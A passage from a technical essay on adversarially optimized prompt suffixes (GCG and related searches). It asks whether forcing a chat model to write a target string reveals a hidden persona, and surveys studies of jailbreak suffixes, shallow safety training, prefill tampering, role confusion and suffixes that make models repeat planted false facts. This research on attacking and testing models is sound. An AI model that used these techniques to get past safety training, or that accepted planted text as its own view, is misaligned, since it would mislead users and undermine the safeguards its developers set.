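With the numbers from the Edgar example and ε = 0.01, this comes to 4.9. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making Edgar a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences.

The second condition requires much more than a nonzero probability of the behavior. Imagine a model that makes each sentence rude with a probability of 1%, regardless of what came before. No prompt can make rudeness more likely, and the model has no rude component in the theorem's sense. Twenty rude sentences in a row have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and longer runs are rarer still, so there can't be a persistently rude component with a fixed weight. To meet the theorem's conditions, a model must already have something like a persona,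 and a search for Edgar is supposed to find out whether it does.

Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory with a substitute, a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They used the copy's text as prompts for the original model. After about three sentences, the original's predictions had moved close to the copy's, roughly as the theory predicts, and its behavior had changed too. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The results fit the theorem, but a model that continues in the tone of its prompt might behave the same way without containing two separate components.

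The guarantee also covers only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the proof would work for paragraphs, with different values of α and β. In a conversation, a user needs more text to bring out P₋, because the model's early replies are likely to come from P₊ and strengthen it. For example, if the Assistant answered two questions in its usual voice, Edgar would be less likely to appear in the third answer.

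The theorem is only loosely connected to the experiments that Geiping and colleagues say it underpins. Its proof builds prompts from sentences typical of the component, while GCG's suffixes are mostly fragments. Forcing a model to produce a number sequence doesn't show that it has a component that recites numbers.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion without the two components. They divide a prompt into a subject and a way of asking about it, and assume that the subject alone determines which answers are possible. They also assume that safety training makes unwanted answers rarer without removing them. From these and some further assumptions, they show that training can't rule out a way of asking that brings the unwanted answers back. Like Wolf and colleagues, they assume that the behavior survives training, so neither argument can establish whether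 it did.

### When a search finds nothing

If a search for "My name is Edgar" fails, there may be no working suffix of the allowed length, or the optimizer may have missed one. Results on random targets show how often the optimizer is the cause. With the same model and computing budget, the best loss fell from 4.02 for published methods to 0.24 for methods that AI agents designed. The copying shortcut reached 0.04 on the same targets. So good suffixes existed and were simple enough to describe in a sentence, but 33 published methods produced suffixes with much higher losses.

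Repeating a failed search helps less than one might hope. Suppose we run it 50 times from random starting points and it never succeeds. If each run has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.058

If a search fails in all 50 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than about 6% of the time. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 failures without a success.

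This limit applies to the search, with its particular settings, suffix length and number of steps, and doesn't show whether a working suffix exists. A search that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row, even though a working suffix exists. If a method always gets stuck in the same way, its success rate can be zero for a string that another method forces easily.

We also can't treat the failures as a random sample of all prompts. Fifty standard GCG runs test about 12.8 million suffixes. Even if these were independent random draws from the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, the rule of three would only cap the share that work at about one in four million, so more than 10⁸³ could still work.

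We can learn more from a failed search if we know how often the search succeeds when a solution exists. To measure this, we can write some prompts, record the model's answers, and test whether the search can force those answers without being given the prompts. Suppose it forces 45 of 50 answers. If we had thought a suffix for the Edgar sentence was as likely to exist as not, one failed search should lower our estimate that it exists from 50% to about 9%. If the search had forced only five of the 50, the estimate would fall only to 47%. Both figures assume that the Edgar sentence is about as hard to force as the known answers, which is difficult to check.

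For some behaviors, every practical search could fail. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into 256 seemingly random bits. If a model behaved differently only when its input produced one particular pattern of bits, nobody would know how to find such an input. But someone who understood the rule could still estimate the behavior's probability as about one in 2²⁵⁶. So a search can fail even when the behavior has a small, nonzero probability.

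This is one reason to estimate probabilities from activations, without first finding an input that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton's method records the final activations for a set of ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It then pairs each of these parts with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations, and counts how many would produce the token. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches over inputs often find no example for the rarest tokens and so return an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoids these zero estimates, but it treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate rare events.

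Parulekar and Liu instead approach the rare event in stages. They start with typical activations, keep those that come closest to producing the token, and vary them in small steps that stay near the typical ones. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. If one in ten activations passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than recombination for models with one and four layers, and about as accurate for two layers. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. Both methods can also count activations that no real text would produce, and the tests so far cover only single tokens in very small models.

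Failing to force one sentence is even weaker evidence about a persona, because the same persona can show up in many ways. A model might never write "My name is Edgar" under any 20-token suffix and still introduce itself as "Ed" and complain about mornings for the rest of the conversation. A search would count as evidence against the Edgar persona only if it failed on many different sentences Edgar might say, and if we knew that it can usually force sentences like them.

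## How do optimized suffixes bring about the target string?

An optimized suffix usually looks like a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation. Geiping and colleagues found the same techniques in many of the suffixes from their searches, which were mostly run on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of these techniques could make a model write "My name is Edgar" without changing its persona, so knowing how a suffix produced that sentence helps us judge whether it is evidence of a new persona.

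### Commands and copies

Many suffixes contained code, including commands that define or rewrite text. A model that has read a lot of code can predict what a command would print, so it may write the target string as the command's output. Other suffixes contained plain requests such as "write" or "respond". In both cases, the model can produce the target string without taking on a new character. For example, the Assistant can write "My name is Edgar" as itself if a user asks what a program prints and that is the output.

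The suffix also has to convey which text to write, and the simplest way is to include pieces of that text. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a 2026 survey, describes components of language models, called induction heads, that could make use of these pieces. When a token repeats, induction heads make the token that followed it earlier more likely to come next. If a suffix contains "name is Edgar", they would make "Edgar" more likely once the reply reaches "My name is". Geiping and colleagues didn't look for induction heads, so this is only a likely explanation of why fragments of the target help.

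Their experiments with restricted vocabularies also point to copying. In one task, the suffix had to make the model repeat whatever instructions came before it, including instructions not used in the search. A suffix made only of symbols and punctuation scored 80%, compared with 69% and 73% for two suffixes that could use any ordinary keyboard characters. In another task, the target was a sentence promising a customer a refund. The suffixes with ordinary characters scored between 90% and 100%, and one made only of symbols scored about 10%. The suffix only has to trigger copying in the first task, because the text is already in the conversation, but in the second it has to supply the words, which is hard to do with symbols alone. Each score is for a single suffix, so the comparison is rough.

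We can test for copying by banning the target's words from the suffix, as in the ARCA experiments. Geiping and colleagues ran a similar test on the request "Tell me a joke about", followed by a person's name. They blocked the name's own tokens and searched for other tokens that would have the same effect in its place. With the replacement, Llama-2-13B-Chat told a joke about the right person. But the replacement began with letters that nearly spelled the person's first name, so banning the exact tokens isn't enough to rule out copying. A stricter test would also ban misspellings and translations.

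### Changes of language, style and speaker

Some suffixes included German, Chinese or Russian words. Switching languages can change which replies are likely, but the Assistant can answer in German without becoming a different persona. Even a dramatic change of style can leave the behavior unchanged. When Geiping and colleagues searched for suffixes that made a list of standard refusals less likely, Llama 2 kept refusing, but in Shakespearean English. A suffix that makes a model sound like Edgar may likewise have changed only its wording.

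Other tokens indicate the kind of document. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that unreadable prompts for Wikipedia text often contain tokens such as "wiki", and that those for news headlines contain "title". Tokens indicating a play or a novel could work similarly, and would be more likely to change the model's character, because a model continuing a play has to write lines for its characters.

Geiping and colleagues also found suffixes that contain the names of invented people next to words such as "speak" or "asks". They interpret these as appeals to authority, but a name followed by "speak" could also work like a speaker label in a script. If so, the suffix may have given more weight to another speaker, at least for one line.

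Punctuation can also blur where the user's message ends. Some suffixes contained fragments that resembled the template's turn markers. Others left a bracket or quotation mark open, and the model's reply closed it, as if finishing the user's message. If the model is completing the user's text, the speaker has changed, but "My name is Edgar" gives the user's name and isn't a claim about the Assistant.

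Two studies help explain why a model can lose track of who is speaking. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), a model can infer the speaker from the markers around a message or from the message's content and style. Only the template's special tokens are a reliable guide, but models also use other cues. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured this with probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations which role it assigns to each token. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probes identified text that sounded like an assistant as the assistant's, even without any markers. When style and markers disagreed, the probes' estimates matched the style.

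A suffix could therefore change the apparent speaker through style alone. However, these probes distinguish roles such as user and assistant, and they can't show whether text in the assistant's turn comes from the usual Assistant or from Edgar.

### Rare tokens

Glitch tokens, which are rare in training data, appeared repeatedly in the suffixes for Llama 2. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found more generally that optimized prompts use tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in ordinary prompts. They suggest that a search picks such tokens because poorly trained embeddings give it a stronger signal. Such rare tokens are unlikely to be strongly associated with any character, so their effect is probably closer to a malfunction than to a cue for Edgar.

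Geiping and colleagues saw no evidence that any of these devices is necessary. When they removed code from the allowed vocabulary, searches still found working suffixes, though with less success. A reader also can't tell which parts of a suffix matter from the text alone, because the result may depend on a full stop and not at all on a code command in the same suffix.

### Taking a prompt apart

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of optimized prompts one by one. They used a variant of GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, produce a chosen sentence or phrase exactly. The targets were harmless continuations of Wikipedia passages, averaging about eight tokens.

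They first deleted tokens for as long as the output stayed the same. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about a fifth of all the tokens had no effect on the output. Some of these tokens were there only because a fixed-length search has to fill every position. They could almost never remove the last token. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the training data, but the last token and the first word of the output form a pair about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

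Next, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Half had 15 or fewer, and these tended to be related in meaning to the original token, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes and seem to act as filler, although deleting them would change the output.

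Some replacements changed the output sensibly. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed a phrase about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada. We can test Edgar the same way. If we change "Edgar" to "Oscar" in the suffix and the model writes "My name is Oscar", the suffix supplied the name. But such cases were uncommon. Only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the output. In 59% of those, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one, compared with 48% for the original prompt token.

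Nearly all the prompts stopped working when their tokens were shuffled, even if the last token stayed in place. The average BLEU score against the original output, where 1 means identical texts, was 0.03 after a full shuffle and 0.06 with the last token fixed. The prompts therefore depend on the order of their tokens as well as on which tokens they contain. Some of the effect may come from shuffling splitting up words, since many words consist of several tokens.

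These tests gave much the same results on ordinary prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages, which were longer, without changing the output. So an unreadable prompt may work largely through the same keywords and final cues that matter in ordinary text.

One of their prompts shows how such cues can set up a speaker. The target string was a critic's verdict that a film is a mess but worth seeing, and the prompt contained the word "critics" and ended with a quotation mark. The model then completed the quotation in a film critic's voice, but a single line doesn't show whether the critic would have any further opinions.

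### Evil twins

A target string fixes one output, but a prompt normally leads to many possible replies. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that reproduce this whole range. They took 100 ordinary requests, such as "Describe the star formation process", and sampled 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B. They then used GCG to find a prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. To compare a new prompt with the original, they calculated

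D = average of [log p(reply | original) − log p(reply | new prompt)]

over replies sampled with the original prompt. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two prompts give every reply the same probability.

For comparison, GPT-4 was asked to guess the prompt from the 100 replies. For star formation, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a D of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the unreadable twin. A typical reply was therefore about 80 times less likely with the twin than with the original prompt, and about 12 million times less likely with GPT-4's question.

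GPT-4's question is better than that suggests. It asks for nearly the same information, but the model may word its answer differently, and D penalizes every difference in wording. The twin's advantage may come mostly from getting the model to use the same phrases.

GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did on 92% of the requests when it started from that guess, but on only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Many twins also kept words from the original, such as "aerate soil" in the twin for a request about aerating soil.

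These leftovers probably help explain why the twins also work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins to several models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original request. The share of replies that got the top rating was 71% for Vicuna-7B itself, 75% for Google's Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. Prompts that relied on a quirk of Vicuna's weights would probably not do so well on other models.

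Replacing tokens with a special "unknown" token changed the twins' effect more than that of the ordinary prompts. This seems to conflict with the many harmless substitutions that Rakotonirina and colleagues found, but the unknown token may itself be disruptive, and D is sensitive to small shifts in probability that leave the most likely output unchanged. Shuffling the word order did less damage to the twins than to the ordinary prompts on the Pythia models, more on Mistral-7B, and about the same on Vicuna.

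### Can models use text that looks like gibberish?

The evil twins suggest that an unreadable prompt can carry the meaning of a readable one. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with reading comprehension. They searched for unreadable versions of short texts that two models could translate back into the originals, then asked other models ordinary questions about them. Some texts described things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple math problems.

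| Version of the text | Invented facts, correct answers | Math problems, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable, after the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

These are averages over five models that were not used in the search. The search started from the shuffled version, so it made the texts considerably easier for the models to use, even though people would find them no clearer.

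Much of the meaning came from original words that remained in the unreadable text. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time, those from the original text tended to have the largest effect on the model's activations. The results were much worse when they started without the original words and banned them from the search. The question also helped, as the activations for the unreadable text became more like those for the original while the model processed the question.

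A suffix that makes the model output "My name is Edgar" could therefore be a scrambled description of Edgar, containing words such as "grumpy" and "mornings". This would be better evidence that the model had changed character than a scrambled copy of the sentence would be. A search that bans the sentence's words but allows descriptions of Edgar would favor such suffixes, though it could still find others.

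### What changes inside the model

In a chat model, a few template tokens stand between the user's message and the reply, and attention carries information into them from earlier tokens. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that GCG suffixes that defeat safety training supply an unusually large share of this information, while the user's question supplies very little. If a suffix for Edgar worked this way, the model might give his name regardless of the question. A model that had adopted Edgar's persona should answer a question about breakfast differently from one about his name. Testing the suffix on other questions is therefore informative only if we also check whether the replies answer them.

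*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined whether such suffixes have similar effects inside the model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to recognizable topics or patterns. The study listed the most active features for each suffix and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both. The overlap averaged 0.36 between two suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and random text. If each list had 100 features, two suffixes would share about 53, while a suffix and random text would share about 17.

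The suffixes share features, so they aren't arbitrary noise to the model. But they were all optimized for similar purposes, and the shared features may reflect the kind of reply they were meant to produce. The overlap doesn't show that the features represent a character, or anything else a person would recognize.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang compared evil twins with their originals inside 17 small open models. Simple classifiers could distinguish the two using a handful of activation values. But setting those values to zero usually changed the output about as much for ordinary prompts as for twins, so the twins don't seem to depend on separate mechanisms. The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the chat models, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar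 again in the last few.

Two prompts can therefore produce the same words through somewhat different computations. To test this for Edgar, we could compare the model's middle-layer activations under the forcing suffix with those under a plain description of him. If the activations match only in the last few layers, where the model is about to write "Edgar", the suffix has probably reproduced the sentence without much of the character.

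### What readable prompts gain and lose

A readable suffix would make many of these tests easier, because we could see whether it quotes the target sentence or describes a person. The usual way to get one is to add a fluency penalty that discourages gibberish, as in *BayesPO* and *BayesPrompt*. For simple classification, this can work with little loss of accuracy. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports prompts that are more fluent than those from an AutoPrompt-style search and comparably accurate.

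The drawback of a fluency penalty is clearer when the prompt has to reproduce particular replies. With the penalty, Melamed and colleagues' twins contained fewer strange tokens but were further from the original prompt on 70% of the requests. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept only vocabulary tokens that occur in English text, removing about 15,000 of the 32,000. This also left fewer odd characters and had no significant effect on how well the twins worked.

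A stronger fluency penalty makes a prompt more readable but usually weakens its effect. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) therefore extends GCG to search for a range of prompts at once. These prompts all activate a chosen feature inside a model, and they range from fluent ones with a weaker effect to less fluent ones with a stronger effect.

A more fluent prompt doesn't necessarily make it clearer why the prompt works. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to a GCG search for prompts that activate a feature, larger penalties led to weaker activations. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features on how clearly they showed the pattern each feature responds to, and a moderate penalty did not significantly change the scores. Even without a penalty, prompts that activated their feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret. A suffix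 for Edgar could likewise be fluent and still leave us unsure whether it describes him or only makes the model produce the sentence.

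## Does the behavior continue after the target string?

Suppose a suffix makes a chat model begin its reply with "My name is Edgar". The model might then complain about mornings, or it might add that it is really an AI assistant and ask how it can help. The target loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the words "My name is Edgar".

### Why an opening might be enough

Zou and colleagues wanted models to answer requests that safety training had taught them to decline. Their target string was only an agreeable opening that repeated the request, and they relied on the model to continue from there. They reasoned that a model in a "state" where this opening is likely would probably go on to answer, and they describe the opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode". They had considered using a complete answer as the target, but a request has many possible answers, and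 the one they picked might be unlikely for that model. A complete answer also fits only one request, while they wanted a suffix that worked for many.

The target string repeated the request because a suffix can produce a shorter target, such as "Sure", by changing the subject. For instance, the suffix might ask for a joke instead, and the model would then say "Sure" and tell one.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason why an opening can matter so much. The paper compares chat models with the base models they came from, measuring how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had mostly changed how replies begin, so a reply that starts in an unusual way may continue much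 as the base model would.

An opening can also steer a model toward refusing. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues began its replies with the first words of a refusal, the share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. The model had not been trained to refuse, but it had learned from its training text to continue a refusal once one had begun. This is good evidence that a few words can set the direction of a whole reply.

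Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration on early tokens to how models are trained. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break off. When a model learns from rewards for its own replies, it soon stops producing harmful openings, so it rarely gets penalized for what would come after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that a model learns little from the later words of a refusal, because it can already predict them from the first ones. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and each later token 0.95. The first token has a loss of 3.0 and the others 0.05 each, so training raises the first token's probability the most.

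Evidence for continuation also comes from work unrelated to safety. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers steer its later ones, even without a request for consistency from the user or in the system prompt. Removing a single direction from the activations eliminated this "self-commitment" in all 22 models tested. If the model's turn in a conversation contains "My name is Edgar", the same tendency could make further Edgar-like answers more likely.

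That wouldn't necessarily make Edgar a persona. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) studied how a model responds to advice after seeing its first answer to a question again. Seeing a correct answer again protected the model from bad advice, but seeing a wrong one again also kept it from taking good advice. The protection against bad advice held whether the prompt attributed the answer to the model or to another participant. A model can therefore stick to text in its context without treating that text as its own view.

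### Training that reaches further into a reply

Safety training can extend past the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Afterward, the model avoided a harmful answer in at least 95% of tests in which the researchers wrote a harmful start to its reply. Its ordinary answers were nearly as good as before.

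*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a similar effect by training in stages. It measures how far training lowers the log-probability of the tokens in unsafe replies. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average reduction was 3.3 with a standard method, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the staged method, which makes it about 8,000 times less likely. However, *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still describes safety training in current models as shallow.

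A model can also return to its usual behavior after forced text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model in the middle of a harmful answer starts refusing again if someone inserts the template marker that opens the Assistant's turn. In an ordinary conversation, that marker comes before every new reply, so a suffix might keep a model talking as Edgar to the end of one reply but stop working when the next turn begins. The experiments covered only harmful answers, so they don't show whether the marker would also bring the Assistant back from a harmless character.

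### Replies that turn back

Geiping and colleagues saw some models return to normal within a single reply. They searched for suffixes that made chat models open with a two-word insult. With one suffix, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced the insult, then apologized and said it could not comply with the request. The suffix still scored 100% because the score counted only the target string. With another, Llama-2-13B-Chat followed the insult with "This is a safe and respectful space!" That suffix scored only 43%, so it produced the insult less reliably.

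Geiping and colleagues note that replies often returned to normal once the model closed a bracket or quotation mark that the suffix had left open, as if it had finished the user's text and begun its own answer.

Other replies continued the behavior after the target string. One suffix got Llama-2-7B-Chat to name Dwight Schrute, a character from the sitcom *The Office*, as president of the United States, and the model then added to the invented facts. When the target was a long run of repeated words, the reply turned into gibberish instead of continuing the pattern or returning to normal. Geiping and colleagues chose these replies as illustrations and don't report how often each outcome occurred.

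*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the behavior continues. They ran GCG on four chat models, using openings that agree to the request as targets, and sorted the replies into four groups. In a direct refusal, the model does not agree at all. An incomplete reply might repeat the opening and stop. An unfaithful reply continues but is off topic, vague or unrealistic, for example because the model answers sarcastically. Only in the fourth group did the model do what it had agreed to do.

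| Model | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Complete and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% | 11.2% |

The last column is similar for all four models, but the reasons for failure differ. On Llama-2, most searches never got past a refusal, but nearly half of the replies that did went on to do what their opening said they would. On Gemma-2, 96% of the replies got past a refusal, but only about 12% of those were complete and faithful.

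A better optimizer would not have helped much. As the target loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful replies became more common, and more than 80% of attempts still failed. Many replies also failed when Zhu and colleagues wrote the opening for the model, so that no optimization was needed. They suspect that developers had trained the newer models to correct themselves after a bad start.

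Training discourages all of these targets, so a model might be more willing to continue as a harmless character. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested continuation with trivial preferences. They asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice in all seven phrasings. Then they put text favoring the other option into the model's own turn.

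Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. When Wang and colleagues wrote the first 25 or so words of its answer, their figures imply that it returned to its own preference in fewer than 20% of cases. When they instead wrote a complete earlier answer and had the user ask for a final choice, it returned in about a third of cases. When they wrote the start of its reasoning, which leaned toward the other option without settling on it, it returned in 49% of cases. The model was most likely to keep a forced answer when it was still in the middle of writing it. But the request for a final choice may have prompted the model to reconsider, so the new turn may not be the only reason for the difference.

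Claude Opus 4.5 also sometimes continued a text without accepting it as its own. In 28% of the cases with a prefilled answer, it argued for the forced option and then, when asked, correctly said that someone had tampered with its words. Whether it returned to its preference depended heavily on whether the text contradicted that preference, and hardly at all on which model had written the text. Several other models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, mostly went along with the planted text and almost never identified it as not their own.

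These experiments used a prefill, which supplies the words once and then influences the model only as part of the conversation. A suffix, by contrast, stays in the user's message and could keep affecting later words and turns.

### A test with planted facts

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test of how far a suffix's effect reaches. The test used false facts rather than characters. Because a fact has consequences, the researchers could check whether a model had accepted it or only repeated it.

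In one example from Ho and colleagues, a passage claims that the BBC develops macOS. Asked who develops macOS, the model rejects the passage and correctly answers Apple. Ho and colleagues then append a 20-token suffix to the passage and use GCG to make the answer "BBC" likely. The target string is the planted answer, a period and the token that ends the model's turn. The loss is the average over these tokens.

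The experiment used three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with greedy decoding. For each model, it included only the items on which the passage alone failed to change the answer (248 for Llama, 254 for Mistral and 180 for Gemma), so the success rate without a suffix was zero by design. Before this selection, the passage alone had changed the answer for 42% to 54% of items, so the results apply to the roughly half of items whose answers were harder to change.

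An answer counted as a success only if it conveyed the planted fact without also denying it or giving the true one. Another AI model judged every answer in full, which matters because the models often named the planted answer but rejected it.

| Text added after the passage | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random tokens | 0.290 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Best plain instruction | 0.960 | 0.689 | 0.994 |
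| Optimized suffix | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

The instructions were ordinary sentences such as "Only use the context to answer", followed by a request for a one-word answer. Ho and colleagues wrote ten and report the best one for each model. They chose it after seeing the results, which favors the instruction, but the suffix still did better on Llama and Mistral. Random tokens alone changed 29% of Llama's answers, so some of its resistance was already fragile.

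The suffix succeeded on 88% to 95% of items in a second set of passages, made from real web text with one name replaced, compared with 39% to 74% for the best instruction.

### Was the answer hidden in the suffix?

A suffix could succeed by containing "BBC" in scrambled form. To check for this, Ho and colleagues kept each suffix and changed the passage. In one version, they blanked out every mention of the planted answer, including variants such as the BBC's full name. In another, they replaced the answer with something of the same type, such as Siemens if the answer was a company. In a third, they deleted the passage.

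| Change to the passage | Answer given | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | planted answer | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| Planted answer blanked out | planted answer | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.122 |
| Passage deleted | planted answer | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.050 |
| Planted answer replaced | planted answer | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.061 |
| Planted answer replaced | replacement | 0.903 | 0.736 | 0.594 |

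With the replacement in the passage but no suffix, the models answered with the replacement at most 8% of the time. So the suffixes mostly made the models follow whatever the passage claimed, and only a small share of the successes can have come from an answer encoded in the suffix. The 12% to 15% under blanking may include some educated guesses, since a passage about a British broadcaster still suggests the BBC after the name is removed. Gemma's results are the least clear, because it went back to the true answer on 27% of the items with a replacement.

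The effect also carried over to passages that the search hadn't used. Ho and colleagues optimized one suffix for each model on 20 passages, and it succeeded on 97% of the new passages for Llama, 86% for Mistral and 91% for Gemma. Taken alone, this result might suggest that the suffix had put the models into a general state of trusting documents, like the "mode" that Zou and colleagues had in mind.

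### Giving the model room to object

The high success rates depend partly on keeping the answer short. The target includes the token that ends the turn, so a model that produces the whole target cannot add anything. Ho and colleagues also tried an open-ended target, the planted answer followed by "because". On the same 60 items, success fell from 100% to 75%, and the median answer grew from one word to 88.

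In the failures, the model stated the planted fact and then argued against it. Items with a lower loss failed more often, so a better fit to the opening did not make the rest of the answer more likely to agree with it. The instructions failed in a similar way. When the prompt did not ask for a one-word answer, Gemma's success rate with its best instruction fell from 0.994 to 0.806, because it would give the planted answer and then add that this was wrong in reality.

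Ho and colleagues also tried penalizing the model's own answer during the search. This lowered the success rate by about 18 points and did not improve results on follow-up questions.

The researchers also looked for a general phrase of acceptance that a search could target, like the agreeable opening that comes before a model complies with a request, but they found none. When the best instruction changed a model's short answer, it raised the probability of the planted answer's first token by 0.72 to 0.94 and left the probabilities of later tokens almost unchanged. In longer answers, the instruction had its largest effect around the 15th token, well past a short opening.

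One failure is harder to explain. A suffix for Llama had a loss of 0.008 on the target "Zora Neale Hurston" for a question about the main character of *Their Eyes Were Watching God*, but the model replied that the main character is Janie Crawford and that Hurston is the author. Ho and colleagues point out that the target covers only the start of a reply, but that doesn't explain this case, because the reply didn't start with the target. With such a low loss, greedy decoding should have produced the target exactly. The test may have used slightly different tokens from the search, which can happen when software converts a suffix to text and then tokenizes it again.

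### Questions that follow from the fact

A model that accepted that the BBC develops macOS should also say that the company behind macOS is based in the United Kingdom. Ho and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for 20 passages per model, each requiring the model to combine the planted fact with something it already knew. The questions didn't name the BBC, and the passage didn't contain the answers. The researchers also dropped any question that had the same answer for the BBC and Apple, or that the model already answered in line with the passage.

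The first test used suffixes optimized only on the original question. For Llama and Mistral, the searches for these suffixes reached an average loss of 0.002, so both models were almost certain to give the planted answer to that question. The rates below are for related questions that no search had used, with 98 questions each for Llama and Gemma and 95 for Mistral.

| Text added after the passage | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
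|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimized on the original question | 0.163 | 0.411 | 0.765 |
| Best plain instruction | 0.551 | 0.463 | 0.439 |
| Suffix optimized on several questions | 0.684 | 0.674 | 0.878 |

On Llama, the suffix worked on every original question but on only about one in six of the related ones. The plain instruction was slightly less successful on the original questions but more than three times as successful on the related ones. Someone who saw only the answers to the original questions would have chosen the suffix, which was the worse method for changing what Llama says about the BBC and macOS. On Gemma, most of the effect carried over to the related questions without any help.

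For the last row, Ho and colleagues added five or six related questions to the objective and tested the suffix on the others. With such a suffix, Gemma dated the founding of the company behind macOS to 1922, the year the BBC was founded, and put it in the GMT time zone. Neither answer was a target or appeared in the passage, so optimizing the suffix on some consequences of a fact helped with others. On Llama, the gain over the one-question suffix was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.68. The lead over the best instruction on Llama was less certain, at 0.13 with an interval that included zero.

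However, the new questions closely resembled the old ones, since all 20 passages planted a place or an organization's location. If a suffix already makes the model answer "United Kingdom", it is easier to get the model to answer "GMT" too. The researchers checked for leaked answers and found a token from a held-out answer in a suffix only once, but a suffix can make British answers more likely without containing the answer to the next question.

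### Asking the same question again

In the second test, after the model had given the planted answer, the user asked the same question two more times without offering new evidence. The passage, the suffix and the model's first answer remained in the conversation. The comparison includes only items on which both the suffix and the instruction had produced the planted answer the first time: 207 for Llama, 165 for Mistral and 170 for Gemma.

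| Planted answer repeated | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, second time asked | 0.174 | 0.879 | 0.324 |
| Suffix, third time asked | 0.159 | 0.873 | 0.306 |
| Instruction, second time asked | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.518 |
| Instruction, third time asked | 0.971 | 0.733 | 0.676 |

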